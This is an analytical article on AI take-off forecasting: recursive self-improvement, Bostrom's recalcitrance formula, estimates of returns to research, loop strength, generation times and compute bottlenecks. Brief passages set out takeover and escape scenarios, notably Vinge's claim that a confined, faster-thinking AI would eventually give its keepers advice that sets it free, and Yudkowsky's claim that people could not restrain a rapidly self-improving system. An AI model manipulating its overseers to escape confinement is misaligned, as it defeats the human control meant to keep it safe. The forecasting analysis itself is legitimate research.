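# Take-off narratives and single decisive variables in AI forecasting and strategy

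## Take-off stories and the variables they turn on

Take-off is a shift from the present pace of AI progress to a much faster one, whatever the cause. A take-off story is a scenario, argument or mathematical model that describes how and why this shift happens. Many of these stories depend on a decisive variable, a single quantity whose value determines whether take-off happens, when it happens, or which plan for it is right.

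Authors most often attribute take-off to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the AI systems that come after them, which then do the same. The loop can be partial, as it already is when programmers use an AI coding tool to build the next one, or fully automated, as it would be in a company whose AI systems did all of its research. In the stricter sense, an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, instead define it by its result, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A single tenfold jump in pace, after which the pace held steady, could meet their definition but would not meet the stricter one.

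Take-off doesn't strictly need an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points to the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy in which computers run copies of human minds. Its output doubles in months, although no mind in it is smarter than a person.

### Start, speed and continuity

Debates about take-off often conflate three separate questions: when it starts, how fast it goes and whether it is continuous. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the start date among the things that people probably can't know. But he thinks they can reason about how much a system gains by investing in its own improvement, which is relevant to take-off speed.

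The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied a common measure of take-off speed, the time between the first human-level AI and one radically beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom calls a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

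A take-off is continuous if it passes through intermediate stages. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a test proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which is whether world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (It currently doubles about every 25 years.) Christiano predicts that it will. His position is called "slow take-off", which is a little misleading, since such an economy would be growing faster than any in history. Bostrom measures take-off from the arrival of human-level AI and ignores output, so the same events could be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

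Whether progress looks continuous also depends on the measure. The essay illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal publishes a paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, even though the growth rate is the same. Yudkowsky goes further and expects the underlying progress to jump as well, as it did with the first nuclear bomb.

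### The form of a take-off story

Most of these stories have four steps. The author names a quantity, claims it has a critical value, describes what follows once the quantity passes it, and draws a conclusion about what people should do. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), a philosopher's critique of the genre, uses a similar breakdown with three parts: a quantity, a claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will cause a fundamental break in history.

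Later authors quote the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its variable is a machine's intellectual ability, and the critical value is the level at which the machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better ones and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The paper opens with its strategic conclusion: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

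Good's "unquestionably" needs more support than the premise that a machine can design a better machine, which leaves open how much better and how soon. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches a ceiling (1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2) and there is no explosion. The closest Good comes to a number is his remark that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it was "fairly probable" that double the cost would buy ultraintelligence. That amounts to a claim about returns on investment, and he didn't argue for it.

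The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge adopted Good's threshold but expected it to be reached later. Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up, and even more intelligent entities will be created in even less time. He based his timing largely on the steady growth of computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The date therefore depends on how much hardware a mind requires. Most participants in a 1992 workshop that he cites thought machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might leave the computers of the time ten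 orders of magnitude short. Vinge conceded that the singularity might never come if the minority were right. He concluded that if the singularity is possible, nobody can prevent it, because every advance in automation gives too great a competitive edge, and that people can at best influence the initial conditions.

Yudkowsky moved the critical value from the machine to the loop. His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, where the deciding number was k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce through fission. Below 1 the reaction dies away; above 1 it grows exponentially. He asked what the corresponding number is for an AI, or a population of AIs, that reinvests its abilities in improving itself, and described three cases:

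- With k below 1 there is a "fizzle". Suppose work *w* on self-improvement returns only log(*w*), because the easy discoveries run out and search spaces are exponentially large. A million units of work then return about 13.8 (in natural logarithms). Reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the return by roughly 0.00001, and the process has stopped for practical purposes.
- With k slightly above 1 there is "combustion". AI systems join the world economy, which already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually.
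- With k well above 1 there is an explosion. Farming, science and computing never let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could put its gains directly into faster hardware and better algorithms for its own thinking.

The reactor also shows that the speed depends on the delay in the loop as well as on k. In 1942 k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons arrived late. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. He concludes that in the explosive case people won't have time to react to and restrain the AI, so the preferences of the first strongly self-improving system could mostly determine the outcome.

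### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put the matter as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether from its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit.

In a made-up example, a system has an ability of 100 points, and raising it by one point initially takes 10 person-years of work. A team of 100 people would therefore add 10 points in the first year. If the system replaces the team and does as many person-years of work a year as it has points, it still starts out gaining 10 points a year. Its later progress depends on how recalcitrance, the work needed per point, changes.

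| Who does the work | Cost of one more point | Years to reach 200 points | 400 points | 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team of fixed size | Stays at 10 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| The system | Rises in proportion to ability | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| The system | Stays at 10 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 |
| The system | Falls in inverse proportion to ability | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |

In the second row, the system does all of its own research and still improves no faster than the fixed team would improve it. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, a result that *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* derives from the same formula. In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ability becomes infinite at year ten. This is hyperbolic growth. Bostrom's own model is also hyperbolic. In Thorstad's account of it, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, ability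 reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and it becomes infinite at month 18.

*Superintelligence 6* calls the formula "true by definition", which seems right. It therefore predicts nothing until someone adds claims about its two terms, optimization power and recalcitrance. Bostrom claimed that optimization power will rise, first because success attracts money and people and then because the system contributes its own effort, while recalcitrance holds steady or falls. After a point he called crossover, the system's own work drives most of its improvement. *Superintelligence 6* doubts that crossover comes easily, and gives Google as an example. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. A project has to supply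 a very large share of its own inputs before such feedback speeds it up much.

Some parts of the case for low recalcitrance have held up better than others. One of Bostrom's reasons was that a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet and improve suddenly as a result. A commenter on the guide asks why such an AI wouldn't have read most of it before reaching human level. That is more or less what happened. Chan and colleagues note that AI progress has relied heavily on internet data, and that after 2028 the supply is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress.

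### What AI progress consumes

Current versions of the story replace "intelligence" with quantities that companies can count, such as training compute and experiment compute. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Experiment compute is the amount researchers use to test ideas, including ideas for the next large training run. Both draw on the same stock of chips. Running finished models also uses these chips, which becomes important once models do the research.

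Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. When training efficiency doubles, it takes half as much compute to train a model of the same ability. When the efficiency of running models doubles, the same chips support twice as many automated researchers, which can then look for further efficiencies. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this software loop because developers can put an improved model to work almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction. They estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

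Diminishing returns work against this, because each further advance tends to take more effort than the last. One of Thorstad's examples is drug research, where a billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Another is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, which held from 1971 to 2014 only because increased spending and labour made up for an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. A growing workforce of AI researchers would face the same tendency, and much of the modern argument is about whether that workforce would grow faster than the difficulty of making further advances.

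### Three families of decisive variable

In some take-off stories, the decisive variable is the strength of a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's k is one example. Current models use r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model, progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1.

In other take-off stories, the decisive variable is a scarce input. For Vinge in 1993 it was hardware, and now it is often the compute needed to run experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

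In the remaining family of stories, the variable is a capability milestone, and take-off begins when a certain kind of system exists. Good's ultraintelligent machine is the original example. Crossover is also a milestone, but it is defined by the system's contribution rather than its test scores. Some stories combine families, as Vinge did when he used an input to date the event and a milestone to trigger it.

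How much a piece of evidence matters depends on which family of take-off stories the reader accepts. Anthropic, an AI developer, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. This is a large step towards the milestone for someone watching for an automated researcher. It may matter little to someone who thinks chips for experiments are the limit, since the code still has to wait for the same machines. The figure also gives no direct estimate of r, because it measures who does the work, not how much progress a doubling of the work would bring.

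### The appeal of one variable, and its cost

Forecasters have decent reasons for wanting a single variable. They can put it in an equation and see what follows, as in the table above. They can also try to estimate it from past data and tell a government what to collect. Chan and colleagues, for example, want policymakers to consider mandatory reporting by AI companies, partly to get better estimates of r. Yudkowsky hoped that writing down explicit return curves would force each side to state which of its assumptions history could refute. His earlier exchange of analogies with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), had not settled this. A threshold is also easy to explain to people who won't read the model.

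The simplification has drawbacks. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged one, that his three cases lie on a spectrum that combines several possibly independent dimensions. One of these is the delay in the feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops and treats the time lag of each separately. Tasks that resist automation are another dimension, as are slow steps such as training runs, which can take three months or more.

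A variable also has to stay past its critical value long enough to produce a take-off. Thorstad compares this to world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbolic curve to population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect a plateau of around 11 billion by 2100. A variable being past its critical value today doesn't show that growth will continue through several more orders of magnitude, as most explosion stories require.

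Getting from the consequences of a take-off to a strategy also requires further premises. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for preparing in advance because events will move faster than human institutions can respond, which follows fairly directly from the speed of the take-off. Bostrom's worry that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it enormous power, also depends on rivals failing to keep up. Good's recommendation to build the machine early depended on its being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge accepted Good's idea of runaway improvement but rejected this condition, arguing that a confined mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them helpful advice that incidentally set it free.

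## The self-improvement loop and the returns to research

Several recent authors have tried to work out whether an automated workforce would grow faster than its research gets harder. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how a whole economy produces ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, explains how modellers adapt the equation to AI.

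### The growth equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Its growth follows the equation

rate of change of A = δ × (research effort)^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity, and λ measures how much progress speeds up as researchers are added. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate only 1.4 times, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. β measures how much harder research gets as the easy ideas run out. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

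Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × (research effort)^λ / A^β

As long as people do the research, a company that wants steady growth has to keep hiring. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it. Research effort is then the number of AI researchers that the company's chips can run, which is compute (C) multiplied by A. Substituting C × A for research effort gives

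growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C is fixed, the outcome depends on the exponent λ−β. When λ is larger than β, each gain in efficiency adds enough researchers to more than make up for the harder problems, and the growth rate rises. When λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Growth is exponential only if the two are equal.

The ratio r = λ/β has its threshold at the same place, since r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Its advantage is that people can estimate it without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while effort also grew at a steady rate, then λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. (Ord uses the letter r for 1+λ−β, which also passes 1 when λ passes β but otherwise takes different values.)

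The threshold predates the present debate. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a commentary on earlier work by the researcher Tom Davidson, quotes his description of a "software singularity", in which doublings get faster and faster. This happens if the returns to software research are high enough. Davidson didn't base his whole forecast on it. His median estimate of the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

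### How much depends on r

Suppose β is 1, λ is 1.2, and the first doubling of efficiency (A) after full automation takes four months. Each doubling multiplies A's growth rate by 2^(λ−β), or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. The first four doublings take 4, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.6 months. Even infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4 / (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months.

If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. At month 31, when the equation gives infinite efficiency in the first case, efficiency has risen only about 46-fold in this one.

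| r (with β = 1) | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | All doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 months | 23 months | 31 months |
| 1.05 | 2.9 months | 34 months | 117 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 40 months | No limit |
| 0.95 | 5.5 months | 47 months | No limit |
| 0.8 | 13.9 months | 81 months | No limit |

A small error in r is therefore enough to reverse the long-run forecast, from an explosion at 1.05 to a gradual slowdown at 0.95. Over the first few years, though, the two cases aren't very different. Ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) take 34 months with r at 1.05 and 47 months with r at 0.95. The initial speed can matter more: if the first doubling took two months instead of four, ten doublings would take less than 24 months even with r at 0.95.

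Jones's model caps λ at 1, on the grounds that large groups of researchers usually get less done per head than small ones. Setting λ to 1 and β to 0.8 stays within this cap, gives an r of 1.25, and produces exactly the same 31-month path.

Using the model doesn't require believing in infinite efficiency, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field does. The usual claim is that the accelerating curve could fit well for a while, perhaps over a large range of capabilities, until it reaches some limit that isn't in the equation. Ord also points out that the equation strictly describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because A counts researchers of fixed ability. Developers could use some of their gains to make the researchers smarter, so he thinks the model is something of a lower bound.

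### Estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed methods for estimating such returns in 2024. Daniel Eth and Davidson made a more direct attempt in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected measurements of how fast developers had cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, and the rates varied widely. Training efficiency doubled in 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota and in 16 months for image recognition. In one analysis of algorithms of all kinds, close to half of the classes had seen essentially no improvement in decades.

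Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of these models had doubled about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. The amount of text a dollar buys from a model of given quality had doubled about every 3.6 months, although part of that gain came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months. They compared this with the growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster, which means r is probably above 1.

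They have a reasonable argument that this is conservative. The step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT made the system much more useful without saving any compute, so a measure of efficiency misses most of that improvement. But a count of researchers leaves out the growing amount of compute each of them had for experiments. If some of the progress came from that compute, the researchers contributed less and r is lower.

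Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include compute in their measure of effort. They assume that efficiency triples every year, which is close to Epoch's estimate of a doubling every eight months, and that staff and experiment compute also roughly triple. That puts r at 1, right on the threshold, but both growth rates are too rough to show whether the true value is above or below it. Effort that triples every year doubles every 7.6 months, so r ranges from about 1.5 if efficiency doubles every five months to about 0.5 if it doubles every fourteen, the two ends of Epoch's confidence interval.

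The value of r also depends on which study is used. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year for large training runs, which would make r about 0.8. In another, which covers the whole process of building a model, it grows by a factor of ten a year, which would make r about 2.1. The growth of effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this compute out of the calculation because nobody outside the companies knows what share of total research spending it represents. If that share is already large, effort is growing faster than they assume, and r is lower unless efficiency growth has sped up as well.

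These estimates all come from a period when people did most of the research. Applying them to an automated company assumes that adding copies of an AI model increases research output about as much as adding people does.

### The strength of the loop today

Because r describes a company whose AI systems do all the research, it can't show whether the loop is self-sustaining now. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition with three factors:

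loop strength = r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency)

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. The simple model is a special case in which doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, so the second and third factors multiply to 1 and the product equals r.

To quantify the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. On past trends, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

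Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of around tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because staff were assessing their own productivity.

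At 9% per point, the strength of the loop is about 0.6. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a reactor with k below 1. An initial gain leads to another 0.6 times as large, then to one 0.36 times as large, and so on, until the total is about 2.5 times the initial gain. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without the process becoming self-sustaining.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, whereas the condition concerns the return on the next point. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the recent return would be about 17%, above the threshold. There is no evidence that the gains were distributed like this. But Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that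 evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

A loop strength above 1 might not last either. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts" that end when the other process accounts for most of the compute. They also consider an acceleration that stays narrow, in which AI systems become much better at optimizing algorithms and at other easily checked work, while the skills that matter to most of the economy improve more slowly.

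### The time for one turn of the loop

The growth equation assumes that improvement is continuous, with each gain immediately speeding up the next. But a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time. It plays the same role as the neutron delay in Yudkowsky's reactor. Ord shows that the generation time determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date before which capability passes every finite level.

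If every turn of the loop takes at least three months, a company completes at most four a year. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date, however fast the gains grow. An asymptote requires infinitely many turns in a finite time. Turns of a year, six months, three months and so on, each half as long as the last, would all fit into two years. Turns of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on would not fit into any finite period, because their total length grows without limit. If the turns shorten fast enough, adding the same fixed amount on each one is enough to produce an asymptote.

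Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some turns of the loop can take seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software tools around it. But those tools account for a small part of a system's research ability, and a model that improved only its tools would soon run out of improvements to make. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades.

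Suppose each turn of the loop multiplies capability by 1.5. If a turn takes a year, capability grows 1.5-fold a year. As AI takes over the work and shortens the turn to six months, growth rises to 2.25-fold a year, and at three months it is about fivefold. Growth is faster than exponential while the turns are getting shorter. If three months is the minimum, growth is then exponential, at about fivefold a year, until capability approaches some ceiling.

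This removes the asymptote but may not prevent a take-off. With the same gain per turn, a minimum turn length of one month would still give steady exponential growth of about 130-fold a year, and a minimum of one week would give more than a billionfold. Ord warns that running at ten times the human pace would pack a decade of progress into each year and create many of the same dangers. For planning, the length of the shortest achievable turn matters more than the shape of the curve. Eth and Davidson accept that training each new generation could take months, but they expect efficiency gains to shorten training runs as well. That is plausible for some number of turns, but nobody has established how many.

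Ord also concludes that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether growth has an asymptote without strong assumptions, because the answer depends on the whole future relationship between capability and its rate of improvement. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on indefinitely, growth would be faster than exponential but would never produce an asymptote. Many people would nonetheless take the first three months as the start of a vertical climb. A measured loop strength above 1 is evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is proof. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

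### Thorstad's case for scepticism

Thorstad argues against a much stronger claim than most of the recent modellers make, that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines surpass people by roughly as much as people surpass mice. He thinks this claim is so implausible that it needs many excellent arguments rather than a few suggestive ones. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so the claim requires even faster growth.

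His central objection is diminishing returns, which he compares to fishing in a pond without replacing the catch, where the remaining fish are warier and live deeper. He argues that handing the work to AI doesn't remove this effect, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher. But the growth equation already includes the effect as β, and a positive β doesn't prevent an explosion by itself, because the research workforce grows with the number of discoveries when research is automated. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that research in general can accelerate in calendar time even as further improvements require more work, if more contributors can work in parallel and build on shared results.

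Thorstad's own example of Moore's law shows that returns can diminish and still be high. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. If the pace was steady while research productivity fell eighteen-fold, research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. That puts r for chips at about 5. Under the simple model, progress would have accelerated rapidly if the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to chip capacity. A large fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with r far above 1, though this doesn't show that r is high for AI software.

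Thorstad's objection from bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This is a serious problem for the claim that AI will improve by many orders of magnitude in a short time, but much less of one for the weaker claim that years of progress will take months, because a tenfold speed-up would be enough. Thorstad more or less concedes this when he says that diminishing productivity may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

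His points about physical limits mostly concern hardware. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and pushing more energy through a circuit overheats it. A software explosion on existing chips would avoid these limits, but software has limits of its own. As Cunningham and colleagues note, a piece of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

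Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have improved performance only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) likewise calls it very plausible that designing machines has the same diminishing returns as chess. If intelligence improved at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would grow barely faster than linearly.

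Ord's paper partly answers the chess example. Elo, the standard rating scale for chess, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength that gives the odds of one player beating another, so a program whose Elo rises linearly is improving exponentially on that measure. Whether progress counts as linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale. The argument for an explosion still needs evidence that a more capable system is a proportionally better AI researcher, and Ord's reply doesn't provide it. The simple model leaves this question out by counting researchers of fixed ability, and Cunningham and colleagues have to guess at the answer from surveys.

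The philosopher David Chalmers offered some evidence on this point, noting that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, and that it doesn't show whether the pattern would last. Ord's mathematics supports that objection, but the objection applies equally to sceptics who extrapolate from a loop that is weak today.

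### How far the loop falls short

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts far more of the case for an intelligence explosion than Thorstad does. He expects AI to become able to improve itself autonomously and to outperform humans in fields where machines can check their own answers, such as formal mathematics. But he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

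Naam's gap of five to ten times is much wider than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Most of the difference could come from their estimate of how much research productivity has risen since February 2025. Their model would show a gap as wide as Naam's if the rise were only about 1.3- to 1.6-fold, instead of fourfold. That is quite possible, since technical workers in a METR survey that they cite put their own gains from AI at between 1.4- and twofold, which would mean a gap of about 3.5 to 7 times. Naam's range is therefore a reasonable reading of the present loop for anyone who distrusts the reports of Anthropic's staff.

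He supports his scepticism with OpenAI's internal data. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time, and their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of only about 15 minutes. He also notes that Anthropic's account of its own research shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks but completing none autonomously. These figures are good evidence that people remain essential, but weaker evidence about what would happen once they weren't, which is the situation r describes.

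The five-to-ten-fold gap would be far more surprising if it also applied to a fully automated company. Doubling efficiency would double the number of AI researchers, but with r near 1, it would have to increase useful research effort by only about 7% to 15%. Nearly all of the additional labour would have to go to waste. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain this. Naam offers another explanation in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a follow-up from October 2026. He argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones, and that the gains often diminish very quickly.

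In the growth equation, this would mean a low λ for AI researchers. If β were 0.6, for example, λ would also have to be above 0.6, so doubling the number of agents would have to increase their combined progress by more than 52%. Naam's view has some experimental support. METR let an AI agent spend money on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on human labour continued to bring returns. The agent's curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it bears on the weakest assumption in the estimates of r, that adding AI copies increases progress as much as adding people does.

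Defenders of the explosion can reply that such tests hold the model fixed. In the loop, each generation of agents would be more capable as well as more numerous, and better agents might not stop where today's do. This reply is supported by the trend Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which each new point of capability is worth more to research than earlier ones. The pace of progress alone doesn't support it. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but critics in the essay attribute much of the change to rapidly growing spending on compute.

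Another reply is that there are loops besides software. Davidson and colleagues argue that if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion, AI could still accelerate progress by improving chip technology and then chip production. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of different loops add together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, loops in which more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips and data would have to contribute another 0.4 to bring the total to 1. Nobody has measured whether they do, and they would be slower than the software loop.

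## Compute, experiments and other bottlenecks

Bottleneck stories claim that one scarce input holds back the rest of AI research, whereas loop stories claim that one process drives the rest forward. The scarce input is usually the compute that researchers need for experiments. If a company's chips can test only a hundred ideas a month, a million automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

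They could help make up for the shortage, though, by choosing experiments more carefully, running them at a smaller scale or learning more from each result. Economists describe how far this can go with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

### A production function for research

The simple growth equation treats research effort as a count of researchers. To include compute, modellers replace the count with a function of both inputs:

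research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the weight on compute. Doubling both inputs always doubles effort. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1, so modellers use its limit as σ approaches 1, which is compute^γ × labour^(1−γ).

Suppose the two weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, then (σ−1)/σ is −1, and effort is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. A thousandfold increase in labour has only doubled research effort. Other values of σ give very different results:

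| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and effort approaches a ceiling as a company adds labour. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. When σ is 1, effort has no ceiling, but each doubling of labour multiplies it by only 1.41 in this example. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and effort eventually grows almost in proportion to labour.

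A ceiling doesn't rule out a take-off. If σ is 0.8 and the pace of progress rises in line with effort, a thousandfold increase in labour would produce a year's progress in about six weeks. That could meet the definition of an intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues use, even though the acceleration would soon stop.

The rows of the table also start out close together. With equal weights, the first 1% of extra labour adds 0.5% to effort whatever σ is. After labour has grown tenfold, the next 1% adds only 0.09% if σ is 0.5, but 0.76% if σ is 2. It is therefore hard to tell from the current benefits of AI labour how long they will last. For example, METR expects no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but there could still be a low ceiling soon afterwards.

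### What σ does to the loop

Whitfill and Wu (2025) make the most direct attempt to connect σ to take-off in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that an AI can fully replace human researchers and that the company's compute stays fixed, then work out under what conditions software progress would accelerate by itself.

If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that r (the returns to research) must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on labour must be above 1. If σ is below 1, high returns to research aren't enough, because research effort has a ceiling. Progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier to find. But in that case a fixed team of people could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

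The condition for σ = 1 is stricter than it may look. When σ = 1, a company that minimises its costs divides its research spending between compute and labour in proportion to their weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is also about a third, r would have to be above 3 to meet the condition.

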